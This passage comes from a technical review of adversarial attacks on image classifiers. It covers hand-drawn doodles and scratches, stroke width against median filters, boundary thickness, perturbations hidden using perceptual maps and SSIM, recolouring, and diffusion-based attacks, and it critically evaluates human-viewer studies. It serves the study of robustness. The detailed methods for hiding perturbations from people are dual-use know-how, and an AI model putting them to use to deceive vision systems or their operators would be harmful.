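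Drawings with more lines are harder to copy accurately. Four people drew the lines by hand on printed pictures, which the researchers then scanned. Scanning alone changed the model's answer for about a third of the unmarked pictures, so the researchers excluded those. They also compared ordinary drawings with "robust" ones, for which the program had simulated misplaced line ends and gaps in the ink.

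| Drawing | 3 to 7 lines | 8 to 12 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5% | 34.8% |
| Robust | 100% | 68.4% |

The percentages show how often the hand-drawn copy changed the model's answer, among pictures where the digital version had worked. Simulating drawing errors clearly seems to help. The effect of the number of lines is less certain, because the percentages for the robust drawings could come from counts as small as 8 out of 8 and 13 out of 19. Both rows show the same trend, though, and Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to reproduce many lines.

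*Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) limits the drawn area more directly. The program draws black curves 1.5 pixels wide and moves each curve's control points until the network misclassifies the picture. It adds a penalty proportional to the share of the picture the doodle covers only after that, and keeps the smallest doodle that still fools the network. The attack often failed when Nara and Matsui tried to fool the network and shrink the doodle at the same time.

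The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 64 of 400 pictures with one curve and on 247 with three. For ViT, the numbers were 53 and 171. Twenty people then copied the successful doodles on computers and tablets. Against ResNet-50, the copies worked for 81% of the one-curve doodles and 84% of the three-curve ones, so the extra curves did not make the copies less effective. This is consistent with the results for straight lines, since copying eight to twelve lines on paper is harder than copying three curves on a screen.

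Nara and Matsui acknowledge that their doodle attack sometimes destroys the meaning of a picture. In one example, the curves hid part of a crab, and the network then focused on a leg that looked like an ant's. Limiting the doodle's area doesn't ensure that the original label still fits, because a few well-placed strokes can cover the one feature that identifies an object, or draw a new one.

Giulivi and colleagues set a fixed limit on the number of pixels in their scratches instead of using a penalty. Each scratch is a smooth curve defined by two end points and a third point that bends it, and the program cuts off any part that exceeds the limit. With a total limit of 400 pixels in each case, one scratch fooled ResNet-50 on 89.6% of pictures and three fooled it on 97.9%, while five did no better than three. Some of the gain from one scratch to three may come from the additional area, because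 single scratches were often too short to reach the limit and covered 187 pixels on average, against 332 for three scratches together.

They also tested colour, which has a large effect on how much a mark stands out:

| Colours allowed for three scratches | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Fully saturated colours, black and white | 97.9% |
| Shades of grey | 92.4% |
| Colours that already occur in the picture | 87.7% |

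The attack loses about ten points when the scratches take their colours from the picture. That loss may be acceptable to an attacker who wants the scratches to blend in, but Giulivi and colleagues didn't ask viewers whether they do. A colour from elsewhere in the picture can still stand out, as dark green from the grass would on a white shirt.

### Doubling the width of a stroke

None of these three drawing attacks varied the thickness of its marks. Khachaturov and colleagues say only that variable thickness might make it easier to force a particular wrong answer. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing thickness. Its attack places short, straight strokes using only the model's confidence scores. It adds strokes one at a time, choosing the best of 25 random candidates each time, until they cover a set share of the picture. It then tries to replace existing strokes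 with better ones.

The strokes were one pixel wide for a nominal area of 1% and two pixels wide for 2%. They were 24 pixels long in attacks that could produce any wrong label and 6 pixels long in attacks that had to produce one particular label. At 24 pixels, both settings leave room for about 21 strokes that don't overlap, so the comparison comes close to changing only the width. The success rates are for up to 10,000 rounds of queries.

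| Network | Any wrong label, 1 pixel | Any wrong label, 2 pixels | Chosen label, 1 pixel | Chosen label, 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 98.4% | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8% | 95.2% | 69.6% | 70.8% |

Doubling the width doubles the painted area but adds at most 5.6 percentage points to the success rate when any wrong label counts, because one-pixel strokes already succeed on nearly every picture. Forcing a chosen label is harder, and the extra width helps more with that on two of the three networks. The program checks the average painted area over a whole batch, so some pictures may have more paint than the nominal 1% or 2%.

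Thickness probably matters more if the operator filters pictures before classifying them. Giulivi and colleagues tested a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle of the nine values in the 3-by-3 square around it. The filter restored the correct label for 77.1% of the pictures that their scratches had made the classifier mislabel, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 3.7 percentage points. JPEG compression at quality 85 restored the correct label for 41.4%.

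A straight vertical line one pixel wide fills three of the nine positions in the filter's 3×3 window when the window is centred on the line, so the median usually comes from the background and the line disappears. A line two pixels wide fills six of the nine, so the median is the line's colour and the line survives. The defence therefore probably depends on the scratches being thin, although none of these studies tested two-pixel scratches against the filter. An attacker could get around it by drawing thicker lines, but people would also see them more easily.

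### Boundary thickness in the model

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, define "boundary thickness" as the distance an image travels between two levels of confidence as it crosses a model's decision boundary. The term does not refer to the width of a border on a picture.

Take a picture x_r that the model labels "cat", and an adversarial version x_s that it labels "dog". Blend one gradually into the other along the straight line x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s. At each point, let g be the model's confidence in "cat" minus its confidence in "dog". The thickness Θ is the average length of the part of the line where g lies between two chosen levels, α and β:

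$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_r-x_s\rVert\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\{\alpha<g(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over many pairs of images. In their first experiments, Yang and colleagues set α to 0, the value at which the two labels are tied, and β to 0.75.

Suppose the two images are 1 unit apart. In one model, g falls evenly from 1 to −1 along the whole line, so the part where g is between 0.75 and 0 is 0.375 units long. In another, g stays at 1 until just before the halfway point and then drops evenly to −1 within 0.02 units, which gives a thickness of 0.0075. Both models change their answer at the halfway point, but the first model's boundary is 50 times thicker.

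Yang and colleagues found that thicker boundaries were associated with greater robustness. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways, and mixup gave both the thickest boundaries and the best accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and other ordinary damage. Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures, with labels blended in the same proportions. For a blend of 30% cat and 70% dog, the network should be 30% confident in cat and 70% confident in dog, so mixup directly encourages a gradual change in confidence between classes.

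They also trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially, with different settings for five common techniques against overfitting. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher accuracy under attack and a smaller gap between training and test results. The margin, which is the distance from a picture to the decision boundary, did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. This is surprising because the margin seems closer to what an attacker needs to know. However, the researchers could only estimate the margin of deep networks along the direction of an attack, and a poor estimate may partly explain the result.

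The link with robustness is a correlation, and thickness alone doesn't determine how large a perturbation must be to fool a classifier. For example, a linear classifier's thickness is inversely proportional to the L2 length of its list of weights. Doubling all the weights and the constant term halves the thickness but changes no labels, so the same perturbations still fool the classifier. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason why thickness could still help during training. A thin boundary can fit through a narrow gap between two classes at an angle that brings it close to many pictures, while a thick one needs more room and so has fewer such positions available.

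They tested the idea with "noisy mixup", which also blends training pictures with random noise and gives the noise its own label. It produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack rose from 6.3% to 25.7% at 4/255 and from 2.0% to 11.7% at 8/255, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The improvement is modest compared with the adversarially trained WideResNet in Redgrave and Czajka's tests, which kept 45.5% accuracy at 8/255 under a stronger attack.

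## Placing the perturbation where people notice it least

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can choose where to change a picture as well as how strongly. The usual perturbation budget allows the same change everywhere. Several attacks instead use findings about human vision to place changes where people notice them less. If this works, they should fool a model more often without making the picture look worse.

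### What hides a change

The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change people can detect. Sen and colleagues measured it for whole photographs, while a JND map estimates it for each pixel. Engineers first developed these maps for compression, because a program can discard more detail where people won't miss it. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) notes that newer maps also account for what the picture shows.

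Texture hides noise, an effect called masking. Extra specks are hard to see in leaves or fur, where brightness already varies from pixel to pixel, and easy to see on a plain wall. Edges hide noise less well than texture does, even though brightness varies a lot there too, so a good map of where noise is hard to see has to tell the two apart. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ horizontally and vertically, and uses the smaller value. Along a straight vertical edge the vertical value is close to zero, so the program treats the edge as a place where noise is easy to notice.

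Surrounding brightness matters as well. In the map that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) use in *Perception Improvement for Free*, people tolerate changes of about 17 brightness steps in black areas, 3 just above mid-grey and 6 in white. The map combines this brightness tolerance, A, with a texture tolerance, T:

$$\text{JND}=T+A-0.3\cdot\min(T,A)$$

A pixel with a texture tolerance of 10 steps and a brightness tolerance of 3 gets a just-noticeable difference (JND) of 12.1 steps. This is 0.9 less than the sum of the two tolerances, to allow for overlap between the two effects.

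Sensitivity also depends on colour. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, added random noise of up to 15 steps to a patch of almost pure green. The noise was visible in the green values, but the same noise was imperceptible in the blue values. The JND map in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) allows larger changes in blue for this reason.

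Spatial frequency describes how finely a picture varies. The slow fade of an evening sky is low-frequency, and hair is high-frequency. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), low-frequency perturbations mostly appeared as patches of wrong colour, while middle and high frequencies gave less noticeable textures. The paper's attack used a separate just-noticeable-difference (JND) threshold for each frequency band, and it raised the fooling rate by about 10% over an earlier attack that was similarly visible.

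An inspector who zooms in turns a fine pattern into a coarse one, and a map calculated for normal viewing no longer applies.

### Scaling noise by a JND map

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, reshape the perturbation from a gradient-sign attack in five steps:

1. Calculate a JND map for each colour, using the larger of the texture and brightness tolerances at each pixel.
2. Square the values, which widens the gap between textured and smooth places.
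3. Rescale the map so that its largest value equals the budget ε, and give each pixel value the sign of the original perturbation.
4. Divide every change smaller than ε/2 by four.
5. Add the result to the picture.

Suppose the budget is 16/255 and three pixels have JNDs of 100%, 80% and 50% of the largest one in the picture. Squaring and rescaling the JNDs gives changes of 16, 10.2 and 4 intensity levels. The last change is below 8, so the fourth step reduces it to 1. The third pixel then gets a sixteenth of the first pixel's change, although its JND is half as large.

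Because of the rescaling, the changes can exceed the just-noticeable difference (JND). Zhang and colleagues found that the squared JNDs were around 0.001, too small for a successful attack, so they kept only their relative sizes. A squared value of 0.001 corresponds to a JND of about 8 steps, whereas their main test allowed changes of up to 51. The table shows the networks' remaining accuracy in that test, where the attacker had full access to them.

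| Attack at 51/255 | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| One step | 12.9% | 9.0% | 43.6% |
| One step, with map | 29.5% | 9.2% | 58.5% |
| Iterated | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Iterated, with map | 16.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

The map barely reduces the iterated attack's success on photographs. It reduces it more on the clothing pictures, whose plain backgrounds offer few places to hide noise. But the table compares attacks at equal ε, where the version with the map changes most pixels less, so it shows only how much success is lost by using the map. A more useful comparison in the same paper is between the plain iterated attack at about 2.6/255 and the map version at 51/255. The images looked similar, and the map version fooled the network more often. Zhang and colleagues judged the similarity from examples, without a viewer test.

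A white-box attacker rarely needs a map of where people notice changes least when the model is undefended, since perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255 were enough to make Redgrave and Czajka's networks wrong on nearly all the images they had got right. Better placement can help more in transfer attacks, which need stronger perturbations.

*SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that rate image quality, still uses a JND map. It removes noise where the map indicates that people would easily notice it. It also drops changes to pixel values whose gradients are tiny, because these changes add noise but hardly affect the model's score.

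### Minimising perceived colour difference

Zhao, Liu and Larson leave the attack free to change pixel values by any amount and penalise the colour difference that people would perceive. They use CIEDE2000, an international standard formula that compares two colours by lightness (L), chroma, or strength of colour (C), and hue (H):

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\Big)^2+R\,\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

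The S factors weight each difference to match human sensitivity, and R corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. These corrections come from large studies with human viewers. To score a whole picture, the attack squares ΔE at every pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum.

One version, PerC-C&W, replaces the L2 term in Carlini and Wagner's attack with this total colour difference. The other, PerC-AL, avoids the slow search for the right balance between the two terms by alternating between them. While the model gives the correct label, each iteration moves the image towards a wrong one. Once the label is wrong, each iteration reduces the colour difference until the label is correct again. The image crosses the decision boundary many times, and the program keeps the wrongly labelled version with the smallest colour difference.

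Zhao and colleagues forced Inception v3 to give chosen wrong labels to 1,000 photographs. Every attack in the table succeeded on all of them. DDN is an efficient attack that minimises L2.

| Attack | L2 size | Largest change | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 steps | 114 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 steps | 68 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 steps | 112 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 steps | 57 |

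PerC-AL makes larger changes than DDN by both pixel measures but produces half the colour difference. All four attacks succeed equally often, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, the PerC attacks are designed to minimise colour difference, the measure that ranks them best, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the images on viewers. People would probably struggle to see any of the perturbations, since for pictures of 299 by 299 pixels these L2 sizes correspond to a PSNR of about 52 dB or more.

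The method should matter more when an attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong, because that takes a stronger perturbation. When attacks had to succeed by a large margin, the total colour difference was 242 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 136 for PerC-C&W and 115 for PerC-AL. Zhao and colleagues found these PerC images more acceptable to look at, especially in smooth areas of strong colour, which lack the texture that texture-based methods use to hide noise. Neither approach works well in smooth grey areas. Zhao and colleagues also tried combining the two by reducing the colour penalty where pixel values vary a lot within a 3-by-3 square, which moved changes from smooth regions to textured ones.

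### Optimising SSIM directly

A third approach builds a quality metric into the attack. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* splits SSIM into a brightness part and a combined contrast-and-structure part, because their product is hard to optimise. Each part has its own minimum and penalty weight. The weight grows while the image is below that part's minimum and shrinks once the image meets it.

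The paper compares the SSIM attack with the elastic net attack, which penalises the L1 and L2 size of the perturbation but sets no hard cap. Against the most resistant of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the SSIM attack succeeded about 10% more often when images had to have an SSIM score of at least 0.8, and up to 20% more often at 0.9. Changes were still visible in images that scored 0.95 or higher.

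The same paper describes a simpler improvement that needs no new attack. An iterative attack produces an image at every step, and several of these images may fool the model. Keeping the one with the highest SSIM, instead of the last one, raised success by 6% to 11% when images had to have an SSIM of at least 0.8.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, add SSIM to existing transfer attacks. At each step the attack tries to increase

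$$J(x')+\lambda\,\big(\text{SSIM}(x,x')-T\big)$$

where J measures how wrong the surrogate's answer is and T is the desired quality. The weight λ rises when SSIM falls below T and drops when SSIM exceeds it. Each picture therefore gets its own balance, with a stricter penalty if it needs little perturbation.

At a 90% fooling rate against MobileNet-v2, SSIM stayed above 0.90 with this addition but fell below 0.75 for the unmodified attacks. The table gives the results for one of those attacks, DIM, which randomly transforms the picture before calculating each gradient. ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

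| Attack | Success rate | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, 16/255 | 93.1% | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| DIM, 8/255 | 81.7% | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| DIM, 4/255 | 56.9% | 0.927 | 0.139 |
| DIM, 2/255 | 30.2% | 0.979 | 0.059 |
| With SSIM, T = 0.92 | 91.6% | 0.919 | 0.244 |
| With SSIM, T = 0.96 | 83.8% | 0.957 | 0.177 |
| With SSIM, T = 0.98 | 75.2% | 0.972 | 0.134 |
| With SSIM, T = 0.999 | 66.8% | 0.982 | 0.097 |

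Placing the perturbation where people notice it least shifts the whole curve of attack success against image quality, but success still fell as quality rose for every method that Yang and colleagues tested. Part of the shift comes from switching to the Adam optimiser, since the same penalty worked clearly less well with ordinary momentum.

LPIPS is the better check here because the attack doesn't optimise it. At an LPIPS of roughly 0.135, adding SSIM raises DIM's success rate from 57% to 75%. For the momentum attack, judging by SSIM alone would greatly overstate the improvement. At a success rate of about 80%, adding SSIM raises the SSIM score from 0.87 to 0.97 but lowers LPIPS only from 0.25 to 0.23.

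### Equal success or equal quality

Yang and colleagues argue that comparing success rates at the same ε is unfair, because some attacks succeed more often just because they change more pixels. Viewers' judgements support this argument. When Zhao, Li and colleagues compared four attacks at an ε of 16/255, viewers found some much easier to see than others.

To compare attacks fairly, researchers should either adjust them until all succeed equally often and then compare how the images look, or match the images for quality and compare success rates. Either way, they should use a quality measure that none of the attacks optimised, preferably human judgement.

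Wang, Feng and colleagues made both comparisons. They adapted three transfer attacks in two ways. The spatial version multiplies each step by the JND map described above. The frequency version cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then changes each pattern's strength in proportion to that pattern's JND.

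They first tuned the attacks so that their average success rates across six target networks were nearly equal. Ten volunteers then saw each attacked image beside its original for two seconds and rated it from 1 (bad and very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The average success rate of each version is in brackets.

| Attack | Unmodified, 14/255 | Spatial version | Frequency version |
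|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.79 (27.8%) | 2.88 (27.8%) | 3.79 (29.8%) |
| Ten steps with momentum | 2.12 (38.6%) | 3.17 (38.8%) | 3.80 (39.5%) |
| DIM | 2.15 (49.5%) | 3.15 (50.3%) | 3.58 (50.5%) |

For the second comparison, they lowered the budget of the unmodified attacks until their images scored the same on FSIMc, a full-reference metric, as those from the modified attacks. At that matched quality, the spatial versions had success rates 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points higher than the unmodified attacks, and the frequency versions 10.1 to 13.1 points higher.

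Only ten viewers took part, but each rated 50 images per attack, and the gains over the unmodified attacks are a full grade or more. If viewers' personal averages varied with a standard deviation of half a grade, chance would typically move a ten-person average by only about 0.16. The ranking of the three versions is therefore believable, but the differences within the last column are too small to trust. Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they call the frequency-shaped images almost imperceptible, because these images scored just below 4, the grade for slight distortion on their scale.

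### Noise in complex regions, tested on 35 people

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, decide where to put noise by local entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels around a pixel are:

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of nearby pixels in the i-th range of grey levels. A patch with a single grey level scores 0. In their viewer study, the attack changed only pixels with a score above 4.2. If the logarithm has base 2, a patch with about 18 equally common grey levels scores 4.2.

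They attacked 80 photographs with both the plain iterated attack and the entropy version, running each until Inception v3 was 99% confident in a chosen wrong label, so the two versions were equally successful. Then 35 people each judged 240 pairs of pictures as identical or different, seeing each pair for five seconds. A third of the pairs showed the original twice, to measure how often people reported a difference when there was none.

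People answered "identical" in well under half of the pairs with the plain attack and in well over half of those with hidden noise. The study collected 2,800 answers for each kind of pair, and the difference between the attacks was very large compared with the variation between people. This is strong evidence that placement matters, at least for this network and this baseline. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation might have been a stronger baseline than the plain iterated one.

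In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, people said "identical" significantly less often when comparing an original with its hidden-noise version than when comparing two images that really were identical. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people don't perceive the hidden noise as a difference from the original. Some artefacts remained around strong edges, probably because an edge can have high entropy and still hide noise poorly.

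### Newer methods

IFAP, an attack Yoshida and Okuda published in December 2025, fits the noise to the picture's frequencies. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the attack calculates a perturbation from the model's gradients, converts it to wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform, and limits the strength of each frequency according to how strong that frequency is in the original image. A photograph of woven fabric would therefore receive noise with a fabric-like mix of coarse and fine patterns.

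The university reports that IFAP's images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing attacks. One of the measures, which was new, compares the shape of the noise's frequency profile with that of the picture. The attack is designed to make the two match, so a high score is weak evidence that people will overlook the noise. Most photographs also vary most strongly at low frequencies, and noise with the same profile would too. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* found people more sensitive to low-frequency changes, so a test with human viewers would be especially useful, but the university's announcement doesn't mention one.

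Dutta and Zhang apply the same ideas to a patch, a small square that an attacker may change without limit. Their program looks for a place that strongly influences the model but has enough texture to hide changes. It then penalises changes in sensitive spots and tries to alter only each pixel's brightness and saturation, because people notice these changes less than changes in hue. They describe the patches as highly imperceptible.

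*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) presents an attack that changes the lighting of a face, and includes a well-designed viewer test. After practising on clean and attacked examples, each person judged 25 original images and 25 from each of three attacks. Viewers noticed the lighting attack less than the other two.

### Whether hidden noise survives filtering and transfer

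JPEG compression discards fine detail and fine variations in colour because people hardly miss them. Noise that an attacker hides in the same places might therefore be the first thing compression removes. Noise tailored to one picture and one surrogate model might also work less well on other models.

The measurements only partly support these worries. At the same required confidence, PerC-C&W resisted JPEG compression and reduced colour depth better than Carlini and Wagner's attack, and PerC-AL resisted them better than DDN, probably because the PerC attacks change pixel values more. The plain iterated attack survived best, but its images were visibly worse. Doshisha University says that IFAP's noise also withstands JPEG and blurring better than the noise from other attacks. This would make sense if much of IFAP's noise is coarse, since JPEG and blurring mainly remove fine detail.

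The PerC attacks transferred poorly, though no worse than their closest rivals. With the large confidence margin, PerC-AL fooled VGG-16 on 7.2% of pictures, compared with 5.7% for DDN. The plain iterated attack fooled it on 10.6%.

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested attacks designed for transfer, and their averages over six networks conceal a difference between undefended and adversarially trained targets. These are the average success rates for DIM and its two adapted versions:

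| Attack | Three undefended networks | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 66.9% | 32.1% |
| Spatial version | 66.5% | 34.1% |
| Frequency version | 55.2% | 45.8% |

The spatial version improves the images and barely weakens the attack, whether or not the network is adversarially trained. The frequency version looks better still and gains about 14 points against adversarially trained networks, but it loses about 12 against undefended ones. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement in quality as free, which is true on average but not for an attacker whose target is undefended.

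## Changing colour or content without a pixel limit

An unrestricted attack has no limit on how much it can change pixel values. It may turn a white wall blue, smooth out a texture or redraw a background, as long as the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for changes of a few brightness steps, so a recoloured wall is far outside what the network has learned to resist. But without a pixel limit, the attack's design does not guarantee that the image stays close to the original.

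Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define a successful unrestricted attack by three conditions. People give the changed image x′ the same label as the original x. The model labels x correctly and x′ wrongly. And people rate x′ as about as real as an untouched picture:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

Here R is a viewer's rating of how real a picture looks, and Δ is the largest difference in average rating one is willing to ignore. The untouched pictures come from the same source as the attacked ones, so an attack on old, badly lit snapshots only has to produce pictures that look like other such snapshots.

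### Recolouring parts of a picture

SemanticAdv, the simplest of these attacks, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture by separate random amounts. It leaves brightness unchanged to preserve shapes. If the model still labels the picture correctly, the attack draws new shifts, up to 1,000 times.

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, object that this ignores what the picture shows and often produces unnatural colours. Their own attack first divides the picture into regions such as people, sky and furniture. It describes each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. It then keeps the lightness and shifts the other two values by region:

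- People keep their original colours.
- Plants stay between green and yellow.
- Sky and water stay between green and blue.
- Everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour.

ColorFool's early attempts use only a small fraction of each random colour shift, so the attack can stop at a mild recolouring if that fools the classifier. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues claim that people will see even large changes of this kind as natural, since a curtain can be almost any colour. The claim is plausible, but Fazlija and colleagues list ColorFool among the attacks whose designers judged image quality only with automated metrics.

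Two later attacks also choose colours by region. cAdv adjusts the colour hints given to a colorization model, which colours black-and-white photographs, until the output fools the classifier. Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region with colours found in regions of the same type in a large collection of real scenes.

### Editing through a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. To edit a photograph, a program can turn it into a partly noisy version, alter that version, and use the model to remove the noise. The model has learned what photographs look like, so the result should look like one even if many pixel values have changed a lot.

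DiffAttack and ACA both alter a compressed code of the picture, which the diffusion model works with instead of pixels. DiffAttack adjusts the code over 30 rounds and preserves the layout using the diffusion model's attention maps, which relate parts of the picture to one another. ACA takes ten steps and limits how much the code can change, but not how much the pixels can.

AdvPP treats the attack as drawing a random picture x from a distribution with two factors:

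$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_{\text{target}})\cdot p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{original}})$$

The first factor is high when the classifier gives the picture the attacker's label, and the second is high when the picture keeps the meaning of the original. A picture is likely to be sampled only if both factors are high.

### How SCOOTER tested the claim

Fazlija and colleagues ran these three diffusion attacks and three colour attacks (SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF) on a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of 4/255. They excluded ImageNet photographs with watermarks, filters or more than one labelled object, then chose 2,966 that the network classified correctly with high confidence. Viewers saw only the attacked images that fooled the network.

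The study had 346 participants, each of whom judged one attack. They first passed a colour-vision test and a comprehension check, which required picking out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more pictures served as attention checks.

The instructions explained that some modifications are subtle and gave examples such as odd colouring and unusually sharp edges. The ratings therefore indicate what someone looking for such changes would notice.

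### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A small study can miss a large difference between the average ratings of attacked and untouched pictures. If researchers treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an attack is invisible, they are rewarded for testing too few people. Two invented studies show the problem. The interval in the last column is the range of differences that fit the data at 90% confidence.

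| Study | Measured difference | Standard error | Significant difference? | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small study, visible attack | 0.40 | 0.30 | No | −0.09 to 0.89 |
| Large study, subtle attack | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.02 to 0.18 |

The visible attack passes the usual test, and the subtle one fails it. An equivalence test corrects this by requiring evidence that the difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is ±0.2 rating points in SCOOTER, and then runs two one-sided tests on D, the average rating of real pictures minus that of adversarial ones. The first test checks whether a D of −0.2 or less can be ruled out, and the second does the same for a D of 0.2 or more. An attack counts as imperceptible only if both can be ruled out, which happens when the whole 90% interval for D lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In the table, only the subtle attack passes.

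The choice of margin matters a lot when the result is close. Fazlija and colleagues based theirs on how much ratings of untouched photographs vary between groups of viewers. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 people for each of the first three experiments. In the SemanticAdv experiment, the overall average for these photographs was 0.92, and the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, all within 0.2 of it. This makes ±0.2 a reasonable allowance for chance variation, but it doesn't show how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious.

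### All six attacks failed

| Attack | Fooling rate | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The smallest gap is more than five times the margin, so a somewhat wider margin would not have changed the outcome. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that a difference exists, just as a non-significant result does not prove that a perturbation is invisible. But here the test against a gap of 0.2 or more gave a p-value of 1.000 for every attack, so the data strongly support a gap larger than the margin.

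A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, also failed. This transfer attack searches for the smallest change that fools a set of surrogate networks. Another 50 people gave its images an average score of −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, but it fooled the target on only 3.6% of pictures.

Over the six main experiments, ratings of real and adversarial images differed by 2.14 points on average, about 1.7 times the typical spread of the ratings. Treated as a rough d′, this ratio is close to the 1.85 for M-Attack-V2's added noise at 16/255. The studies used different targets and scales, but this comparison gives no evidence that removing the pixel limit makes an attack harder to notice.

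Each attack produced different flaws. NCF often spread strong colours over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinctive patches. DiffAttack made textures unrealistically smooth and damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA's pictures only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object in an abstract form.

AdvPP and ACA also affected how people judged the real photographs. Average ratings for these photographs were 0.59 with AdvPP and 0.72 with ACA, compared with 0.92 or more in the other four experiments, and viewers took about 8 seconds per picture instead of about 6. People who have to look for subtle edits apparently become less sure of unedited pictures too, so the gap between the real and adversarial ratings is a better measure than the adversarial rating alone.

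The attacks were probably more visible because they targeted a defended network. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a defended network forces larger changes than the undefended networks in the original papers did. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack targeted an undefended network, and eight viewers flagged only 43% of its images.

Edits not meant to fool a classifier can be much harder to spot. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged real photographs and photographs in which a program had filled in a selected area with new content. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs and 63.8% of the edited ones, a d′ of about 0.9. Their accuracy on edited photographs fell to 56.2% for a version without the faint traces that such programs leave outside the edited area. Modern tools can therefore make convincing changes, and the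 difficulty seems to be making one that also fools a robust network.

SCOOTER does not test one of its own three conditions, because viewers never had to name the object. This matters most for ACA. Of its rated images, 53% also fooled all four other networks that Fazlija and colleagues tried, although the attack had used none of them. ACA may transfer well, or it may make some objects so abstract that the original label no longer fits and all five networks are right to give a different one. Only a naming test could distinguish these explanations.

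### Whether success comes at the cost of visibility

Fazlija and colleagues write that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how imperceptible its changes are. Their own table suggests otherwise. Rank the six attacks by fooling rate, and again by visibility, with the lowest rating as the most visible. AdvPP, SemanticAdv and NCF have the same place in both lists. cAdv ranks two places higher for visibility than for success, and ACA and DiffAttack each rank one place lower. With d for the difference between an attack's two ranks and n for the number of attacks, Spearman's rank correlation is

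$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot 6}{6\cdot 35}\approx 0.83$$

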